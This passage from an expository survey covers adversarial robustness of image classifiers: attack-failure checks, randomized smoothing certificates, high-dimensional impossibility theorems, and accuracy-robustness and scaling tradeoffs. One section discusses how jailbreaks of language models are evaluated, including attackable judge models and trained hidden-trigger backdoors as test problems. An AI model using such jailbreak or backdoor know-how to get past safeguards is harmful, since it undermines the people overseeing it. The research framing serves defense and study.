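Some results show that an attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Combining the lists in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), an evaluator should be suspicious when:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the model does better than one with full access;
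- random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient search finds none;
- more steps or a larger budget do not increase the attack's success;
- an attack with no budget at all still fails on some pictures.

The last sign is the easiest to understand because, with no budget limiting the changes, the attacker can replace a picture of a truck with one of a frog, so a search that still fails must be faulty. The toy model that rounded its brightness values would show the third sign, since random changes of up to 0.03 would sometimes fool it while the gradient search would never leave its starting point. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) turned such checks into six automatic indicators, each linked to a fix, and tested them on more than 15 models. Passing the checks rules out some common mistakes but does not show that the attack is the best one available.

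The attack software may also be at fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defenses, to compare 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same number of queries. The benchmark scores each attack by how close it comes, across a range of budgets, to the best result any attack achieved. Only a handful came consistently close. More worryingly, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one software library's code and 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions.

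An evaluator who picked the weaker library could follow every published guideline and still overstate a model's robustness. AttackBench cannot fully rule out such overstatement, because it compares attacks with the best current ones, and a better attack may exist.

### When nobody agrees what a successful attack is

All these methods assume that the evaluator knows what counts as success and what the attacker may do. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that neither is well defined any longer in research on language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel has changed by more than 8/255, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, but it can be wrong or open to attack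 itself, and a defense that filters answers in much the same way as the judge will score well even where both are mistaken. Attacks on language models also have no natural limit, since the attacker may type anything.

Attacks on language models are also harder to search for, because text changes in whole words or fragments and gradients are therefore a poor guide. People still find better attacks than automated methods do. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a result impossible to repeat. Some of the warning signs also become unreliable. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that automated attacks with no budget limit often fail even against undefended language models. The failure of such an attack against a defended model is therefore very weak evidence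 that the defense works.

Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with checkable answers. For example, researchers could test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which software can detect far more easily than harm in general. Or they could train a model to reveal a secret key only when its input contains a hidden trigger. Unlike in an ordinary test, the researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so if a search didn't find one, they would know the search was at fault.

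Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection, that success on simplified problems may not carry over to real attacks. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes have failed against color changes, altered weather and printed patches. Rando and colleagues still favor well-defined problems for scientific work, but accept looser ones for showing that a deployed system is vulnerable. They also think that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but that the worst case has barely improved.

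In target recognition, success is easy to define because a picture either contains a truck or doesn't. The limits on the attacker are much less clear, because there is no agreed number for how much paint, netting or scrap metal a crew may add.

### Proofs by adding noise

A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget alters the output. Its guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The method that first worked on large photographs is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. It wraps an existing classifier $f$ in a new one, $g$, which makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, has $f$ label them all, and returns the most common label:

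$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the top label has probability $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the individual changes. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

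The proof works because an attacker who changes the picture by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of copies with the top label can't drop suddenly. It drops fastest if the boundary between labels is flat and lies at right angles to the shift. In that worst case, $p$ falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big)$$

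which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $R$. Nothing in the argument depends on the network's internals or on what the attacker knows.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the inverse normal is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values. An attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over all of them can move each by $0.64/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0116$, or about 3/255. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows changes of length up to 1.74, so this certificate does not cover all of them. Covering them all with the same noise would require a top-label probability of about 99.975%.

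The round budget suits patches even less. Turning one pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1. That change has a length of 1.73, which is already far outside the certified radius.

More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognize the pictures, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the brightness range. The defender must also estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. To certify the full 8/255 budget at 99.9% confidence, about 27,000 noisy copies would all have to receive the same label.

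On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test pictures, the label was correct and no change shorter than 0.5 could alter it. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that length shifts each pixel by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Researchers have since adapted smoothing to budgets of other shapes, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also notes research on the method's limitations.

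A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks that change a picture by more than the certified distance, so that the smoothed classifier gets it wrong. It rates each attack by the radius within which the classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer. An operator who does not know the right answer could therefore receive a certificate for a decoy. The software that produces certificates can also contain errors, and Talluri mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

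### How certificates qualify the robustness claim

The claim that no current defense withstands an informed attacker is too broad if taken literally. Croce and Hein list a model for recognizing handwritten digits that has 98.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Its designers proved that at least 93.32% of its answers stay correct when an attacker can change every brightness value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96% under the same limit, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures, and no adaptive attack within the limit can push it below 93.32%. Proofs for color photographs are much weaker. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that defenses with such proofs could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was allowed large changes.

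The claim should therefore exclude attackers who stay within a certified budget. That exception helps a defender only if something keeps the attacker within that budget. The rules of a benchmark do this, but nothing stops a crew painting a truck from exceeding it.

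## Whether high-dimensional inputs make vulnerability unavoidable

The record of broken defenses shows that engineers have not yet built a robust model for ordinary photographs, but not whether anyone could. Some theorists have argued that nobody can, because a picture contains so many values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so it is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where geometry works very differently than in three. If the argument applied to real photographs, no future defense could make a model robust to attacks on them.

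### Concentration of measure

The argument relies on a fact called concentration of measure. On a sphere with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that covers half of the surface. On the Earth, by contrast, extending the southern hemisphere by a strip that reaches 320 km north of the equator, or 0.05 of the Earth's radius, raises its share of the surface from 50% to only 52.5%. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a hemisphere plus a strip of the same relative width covers 99.7%.

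This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 on a sphere of radius 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each square averages 1/3,072, so a typical coordinate is about 0.018 away from zero. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so very few points reach a height of 0.05, which is nearly three times the typical value.

This result holds for a region of any shape. By the isoperimetric inequality, if a region covers at least half of the sphere, then widening it by some distance makes it cover at least as much as a half sphere widened by the same distance. The argument therefore applies to any classifier, however intricate the boundaries between its labels.

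### The theorem and its proof

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this fact into a theorem about classifiers. Their Theorem 1 treats pictures as points on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and assumes that the classifier gives every point a label. Take a class $c$ whose label covers at most half of the sphere, and draw a picture at random from that class. Then, with probability at least

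$$1 - V_c\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-\frac{n-1}{2}\epsilon^2}$$

the classifier either mislabels the picture or gives a different label to some point within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, measured along the surface. $V_c$ describes how tightly packed the class is. It is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, divided by the density it would have if it covered the whole sphere evenly.

The proof has four steps:

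1. The label $c$ covers at most half of the sphere, so the other labels together cover at least half.
2. Widen the area of the other labels by $\epsilon$ on all sides. By the isoperimetric inequality, it now covers at least as much as a widened half sphere, which is everything except a fraction $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$ of the surface.
3. A picture of class $c$ is safe only if it has the label $c$ and lies outside the widened area. The safe points therefore cover at most that small fraction.
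4. The class may favor the safe points, but its density there is at most $V_c$ times the even density. The chance that a random picture from the class is safe is therefore at most $V_c$ times the fraction, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

Nothing in these steps depends on how the classifier works or how engineers trained it.

With $n$ = 3,072 and a step of 0.05, the safe points cover at most 1.35% of the sphere. The step is about as large as the usual CIFAR-10 budget, since 5% of the length of a mid-gray picture, spread evenly, changes each color value by about 6/255. The guarantee then depends on how tightly packed the class is:

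| Peak density, relative to an even spread | Share that the classifier mislabels or an attacker can push across a boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 98.7% |
| 2 | at least 97.3% |
| 10 | at least 86.5% |
| 100 | no guarantee |

In the first row, the class covers the whole sphere evenly. Its label covers at most half, so at least 50% of its pictures are misclassified even without an attacker. A peak density of 2 is a fairer test, because two classes could each fill one half of the sphere and a perfect classifier would make no mistakes. Even then, at least 97.3% of the pictures would lie within one step of the boundary. At a peak density of 100, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem doesn't establish whether such a class is robust.

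More dimensions strengthen the guarantee if the density stays the same. For color pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and the same step, the theorem would still give a meaningful bound for a class with a peak density of $10^{81}$. Whether it does so for real photographs depends on whether their peak density grows faster with the number of pixels than the density the theorem can handle.

### The premises about labels and distance

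The theorem needs three premises:

- The label of the class covers at most half of the space.
- The budget limits the change by a suitable measure of distance.
- The pictures in the class are spread out over the space.

At most one label can cover more than half of the space, so with ten labels the first premise holds for at least nine. The exception can matter when one class is much more common than the others. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give the example of data with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time and no attack can change its answer. A designer could also reserve most of the space for the answer "don't know". Shafahi and colleagues accept that this might prevent attacks that change one class into another, but an attacker could still push pictures into "don't know", which might be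 enough for a truck crew hiding from a drone.

The measure of distance makes a bigger difference. Each color value in a picture runs from 0 to 1, so the possible pictures fill a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube, and it gives a useful guarantee when the budget limits the total length of the change. It guarantees very little under the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which limits the change to each value separately. At 8/255, even if the data are spread perfectly evenly, the theorem's sharper form guarantees errors under attack on only about 53% of pictures, and 50 of those percentage points are mistakes the classifier makes without an attack.

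A better proof would not help much, as a very simple classifier shows. Suppose it labels a picture by whether the red value of the top-left pixel is above or below half brightness. If the pictures fill the cube evenly, an attacker who can move each value by up to 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of them. Together, those moves can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An attacker limited only by that length could concentrate the change on the one red value and change every label.

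Another version of the theorem limits how many values the attacker may change, which is closer to a patch attack. For evenly spread pictures with 3,072 values, changing 150 values is enough to get more than 99.8% of a class misclassified. However, the attacker can pick those values anywhere in the picture, whereas a printed patch covers one connected area.

### How tightly packed real pictures are

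Photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube because their neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, while nearly all points in the cube look like static. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the size of that part by drawing a box around all the pictures of a class, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most, and calculating its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box filled about $e^{-0.8n}$ of the cube, which for 3,072 values is less than one part in $10^{1000}$. At 96 × 96 pixels the figure was $e^{-2.9n}$, so the size of the exponent grew faster than the number of dimensions.

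With classes this dense, the theorem for the cube applies to the small seed photographs only if the attacker may change a typical color value by at least half the full brightness range. The volumes are rough estimates. The method needed about 30,000 pictures per class, and the team had only 300 of each seed, so they made the rest by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering. These copies may fill less space than new photographs would. But the exponent of 0.8 would have to be about 250 times too large for the theorem to apply to changes of 8/255.

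Shafahi and colleagues give an example in which dimension makes no difference. They take handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and replace every pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical ones. The number of dimensions grows by a factor of $b^2$, and the length of each picture by a factor of $b$. They prove that the same fundamental limit applies to attacks of length $b\epsilon$ on the enlarged digits as to attacks of length $\epsilon$ on the originals. This is partly because a defender can average each block and run the original classifier on the resulting small picture, and averaging shrinks any change of length $b\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ or less.

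Their experiments fit the proof. Ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool as the digit images got larger, but adversarially trained networks withstood changes of twice the length when the images were twice as wide. The extra weakness of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training. CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of 56 × 56 digits, although both kinds of image have just over 3,000 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the greater variety of the photographs, which leaves the images in each class less tightly clustered.

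### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal and colleagues prove that tight packing is necessary for robustness. Suppose that a classifier makes errors on at most a share $\delta$ of pictures when an attacker can make changes of length $\epsilon$. Then at least one class must have a share $1-\delta$ of its pictures inside a volume no larger than a constant times $e^{-n\epsilon}$. The proof runs much like that of Shafahi and colleagues, but in the opposite direction. The safe pictures lie more than $\epsilon$ inside the boundary of their label, and in many dimensions trimming a layer of that thickness from any region leaves very little volume. (Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is the property that helps the attacker.)

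Tight packing alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could be packed into the same small volume. Pal and colleagues add a second condition, that few pictures of one class lie within $2\epsilon$ of the volumes that hold the others. When both conditions hold, one can build a robust classifier by labeling everything within $\epsilon$ of a class's volume as that class and resolving the few overlaps.

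They also construct an example on the sphere. One class lies inside a cap of radius 0.1, with its density rising to infinity at the center, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because the first class has infinite peak density, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee vulnerability. In 3,072 dimensions almost no picture of the second class is near the cap, so a classifier can draw its boundary well outside the cap and withstand a step of 0.05 on nearly every picture. Only the data differ from the numerical example above, which used the same sphere and step.

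The proof that a robust classifier exists does not provide a way to train one. No one has established that photographs meet the separation condition, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that condition generally intractable to check for real images.

An indirect estimate comes from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Every imperfect classifier has an error region, the part of the input space where its answers are wrong. If photographs were distributed like points spread over a high-dimensional sphere, even a small error region would lie close to nearly all of them. The researchers searched for an error region that lies close to as few photographs as possible. They sorted the most densely grouped training photographs into clusters, drew boxes around the clusters, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Then they widened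 that region by the largest change the attacker is allowed to make and counted the test photographs inside it.

On CIFAR-10, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255 expanded a region containing 14% of the images to one containing 29%. The adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues had a similar initial error rate of 12.7%, but its error rate under attack was 53%. Concentration of measure cannot account for the gap between 29% and 53%. On handwritten digits, the corresponding estimate was 8.3% and the model's error rate under attack was 10.7%, which left much less room for improvement.

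Later progress fits this reading. The best CIFAR-10 model of 2024 had an error rate of 26% under attack. This is possible despite the 29% estimate because that estimate applies only to classifiers that mislabel about 14% of unaltered pictures. For an error region that holds 6% of them, the estimate is 18%. However, Mahloujifar and colleagues looked only for a suitable error region, and they warn that training a classifier to match it may be much harder or even infeasible.

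### Why larger pictures are still easier to attack

Networks for larger pictures seem more fragile, although the theorems do not apply to them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, each at four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They included adversarial training and two defenses that clean up the input. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per color value that an attacker needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it normally got right. The required change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures from the smallest size to the largest. Forcing a particular wrong label took a somewhat larger change, but the difference shrank as the pictures grew.

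The total length of the change did not fall for these networks, because a 400 × 400 picture has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one. For food pictures, it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. If the extra pixels had made no difference, as with the enlarged digits, it would have risen to about 12. The larger networks were therefore weaker than they needed to be, since a defender could shrink each large picture by averaging and give it to the network for small ones. This would lose some detail and accuracy but keep roughly that network's resistance per pixel. Higher dimension alone therefore does not make the extra weakness unavoidable, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes from how geometry and data interact or from the design of the networks.

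Some evidence suggests that the vulnerability comes from the networks rather than from high-dimensional inputs themselves. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the natural pictures of a class with all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to it. By their measures, natural CIFAR-10 classes vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions, while the region that an ordinary network labels "cat" extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to almost any picture, including pictures of trucks. However, they sampled the region by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, so the 3,060 figure mainly shows that inputs confidently labeled "cat" lie close to noise of every kind.

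Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and even the most robust networks were far from the natural figure, but it offers an explanation of how networks can be fragile even when the data is tightly packed. The photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, but the network has to label all of it, and ordinary training does little to control the labels outside that part.

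*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) also suggests that the vulnerability comes from the networks. It proves that several kinds of convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, almost always have adversarial inputs close to any given input if their weights are random. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, but it covers only networks before training, not every possible classifier.

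One limit applies to every classifier, whatever the number of pixels. If the budget lets an attacker turn a picture of a truck into one that could equally well show an empty field, no classifier can be right in both cases. Dohmatob (2020) quantifies this limit for two equally common classes in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*. If the attacker can pair 10% of the pictures in one class with 10% in the other and make the two pictures in each pair identical, every classifier has an error rate of at least 5% under attack. Changes of 8/255 rarely make a truck look like a field to a person, but a crew with enough netting and branches can.

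### How far human vision is a counterexample

The theorems prove that vulnerability is unavoidable for some data distributions. Nobody has shown that real photographs have such a distribution, and the evidence on how tightly they are packed suggests they do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that concentration of measure is probably not enough to explain adversarial examples in practice. The robustness claim therefore still depends on the record of broken defenses, and a better defense could make it false.

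Human vision shows that photographs can be recognized robustly despite their high dimension. People identify trucks and frogs in pictures with as many dimensions as those networks classify, and the small changes that fool networks rarely fool people. A theorem that ruled out robustness for every classifier of photographs would contradict this evidence, because it would also apply to people.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a theorem that applies to a person labeling pictures on a screen as much as to a network. It covers every possible picture of a given size and makes no assumption about data. For color pictures of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, their bound implies that changing about 2,600 of the 3 million values can alter the label of at least 97% of the pictures in any class that holds no more than half of the total. But the theorem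 does not establish what share of real photographs is vulnerable, and 2,600 values are enough to draw a thin line most of the way across the picture. Dai and Gifford accept that changes of this kind can be clearly visible to people.

Less visible changes can also mislead people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that people make more mistakes on attacked pictures when they have little time to look. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small changes barely affect people's judgments when computed on ordinary networks, but severely disrupt them when computed on adversarially trained networks.

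*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a stricter test. The attacker would have to take any picture, such as one of bananas, and change it slightly so that a person sees whatever the attacker has chosen, such as a crocodile. Researchers cannot compute gradients through a human brain, so they design attacks on neural networks and hope the same attacks work on people. Human vision has therefore faced only black-box attacks, and nobody knows how well it would withstand an attacker with the full knowledge that the robustness claim assumes.

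## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computation

No known theorem rules out a photograph classifier that resists small changes to the image, but building one might require accepting more mistakes on unaltered pictures, gathering far more training data, or running a much larger network. Mathematicians have proved that some of these tradeoffs are unavoidable for particular kinds of data. Others have only been measured in today's networks, and better training might reduce them.

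### A dataset on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly toward the correct label.

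Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the shift is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging them shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 but leaves the shift at 0.03, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label turns the shift of +0.03 into −0.03, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change that small can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

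No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on at most a share $\delta$ of unaltered inputs, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% at most 19%.

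The 99% case shows why. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones favor the correct class. To be wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. After the attack, the strong feature is right in 95% of inputs and the weak ones favor the wrong class. The classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the unaltered ones where the features disagreed, so it follows the weak features in at least four fifths of them and is wrong each time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, of inputs.

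This trade-off holds for every classifier and any amount of training data, but only for data of this form. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with a shift of 0.04, ordinary training of a simple linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both, which is the best a robust model can do on this data, so the lost accuracy is due to the data and not to adversarial training.

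The example may also explain why some attacks transfer between models. Any classifier trained in the ordinary way on this data will rely on the weak features, so an attacker can fool it by shifting those features against the label, without seeing the model.

Nobody has shown that photographs have this structure. Tsipras and colleagues did find similar behavior in linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. These classifiers gave weight even to pixels with little connection to the label, and restricting ordinary training to the more informative pixels made them more robust but less accurate. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for some benchmarks. The trade-off would then reflect the features that current networks happen to use.

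### How much accuracy a flexible classifier must give up

Two theorems from 2026 cover much broader kinds of data. *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares two ideal classifiers for a two-class problem. The ordinary classifier makes the fewest errors when there is no attacker, and the robust classifier makes the fewest when an attacker can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$. Both may draw a boundary of any shape between the classes. Within any bounded region, the robust boundary stays within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary one if the ordinary one is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners.

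Morris and colleagues take this as support for Nakkiran's suggestion that robust models lose accuracy when the available models are too simple. They describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a limit on linear classifiers, although the theorem Tsipras and colleagues prove covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the new theorem assumes that the data are spread smoothly through the space, which rules out a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1.

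The theorem also measures the distance between boundaries, which can be small even when many labels change. In the example, a typical input is about 0.03 per feature from the averaging classifier's boundary, so moving the boundary by the attacker's budget could change nearly every label. The constant can also grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

The version of the theorem for finite training sets requires enough examples to fill the space densely. For pictures with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the number of examples given by its formula is thousands of digits long. The result shows that flexible classifiers need not move their boundaries far, but it gives no practical assurance that such a classifier can be learned from photographs.

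Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, find that accuracy and robustness can conflict even for flexible classifiers. They measure how quickly the error of the best possible learning method falls as the number of training examples grows, in the worst case over a broad class of two-class problems. They prove that, for some attack sizes, no method can achieve both the fastest rate without an attack and the fastest rate under attack.

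Robustness conflicts with accuracy where the correct label switches back and forth over short distances. A classifier can either ignore a short stretch with a different label and misclassify the unaltered inputs there, or draw boundaries around the stretch and let an attacker push nearby inputs across them. The larger the changes an attacker can make to an input, the more of these stretches a robust classifier should ignore.

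In their one-dimensional example, the attacker can move an input by $n^{-1/2}$. The best achievable excess error under attack shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$, but only like $n^{-1/3}$ if the method must also achieve the best rate without an attack. The second error is larger by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, which is about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants. Both errors still approach zero, so the conflict is mild here. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Javanmard and Mehrabi showing that hidden low-dimensional structure in the data can reduce such conflicts, and photographs seem to have such structure.

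### Parameters and training data

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may need a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the number of parameters to the smoothness of the function that the network computes. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. A low value means that a small change to a picture can't move the output far. Their law is

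$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of values in each, and $p$ is the number of parameters. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the part of the label that cannot be predicted from the input, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below $\sigma^2$. The sign $\gtrsim$ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

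CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each. Roughly 50,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels. With that many, the square root of the ratio of training values to parameters is about 55. Reducing it to 1 takes about 154 million parameters, 3,072 times as many.

The proof counts the functions that a network can represent:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Because of concentration of measure, its output is almost the same for nearly all inputs, so the chance that it matches the noisy labels of all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
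2. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ noticeably.
3. For at least one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

The law covers almost any kind of network, provided the data show concentration of measure, at least within separate groups, and the network fits its training labels with error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law might not apply if designers stopped training before that point. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for data without this concentration, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. The original law is stated for squared error, though *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions an extension to common classification losses.

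The law gives a minimum size for a robust network, but a network that exceeds it can still be easy to fool. To save space on a small device such as a drone, engineers often train a large network and then teach a small one to imitate it. Under the law's conditions, this barely improves robustness, because the small network is still limited by its own number of parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a rough guess at the number of dimensions in which the images actually vary. For handwritten digits, the law then requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust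 networks of the time had at most about a billion.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests another reason why robustness requires more parameters. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap rarely matters on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can shift many overlapping features slightly at once until their combined effect outweighs the correct feature. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, more overlap made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. With less overlap, a network can store fewer features, so it needs more neurons for the same task. The evidence from a real image network is indirect because Gorton and Lewis could neither measure nor control its overlap directly.

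Robust training may also need more data, according to a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that Tsipras and colleagues cite. In their own experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training pictures are scarce, because the attacked pictures serve as extra examples. As the training set grew, this benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then reduced ordinary accuracy.

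### Scaling laws and the human comparison

The study by Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and computation can take adversarial training. The team trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, which they made with several image generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic pictures, one formula simplifies to

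$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss on attacked test pictures, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs.

The formulas helped the team use its computation more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of training computation. Some of the earlier shortfall therefore came from inefficient training. The team's best network trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

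Further scaling looks much less promising. According to the formulas, robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching the human level, which the team also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The record network used a little over $10^{21}$, about a billionth as many. These are extrapolations from one family of networks and one training method, so they might not hold for a better design.

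To find out why performance should level off below 100%, three members of the team labeled the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled their best network. They got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on the whole set is 90.46%.

The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had changed what they showed. Some no longer showed any clear object. Of the invalid pictures, 39% led the network and most of the people to the same wrong answer. In one example, the official label is "horse" but people no longer see a horse. A good classifier shouldn't answer "horse" either, so a benchmark that keeps that label would mark it wrong. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

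The human figure is rough. Participants mislabeled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so altered meaning does not explain the whole 10% shortfall. The attack also targeted the network, and one aimed at people might lower their score further. Even so, perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is impossible at a budget of 8/255. The best network remains about 17 points below people, whether or not the invalid pictures are counted.

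### Current scores

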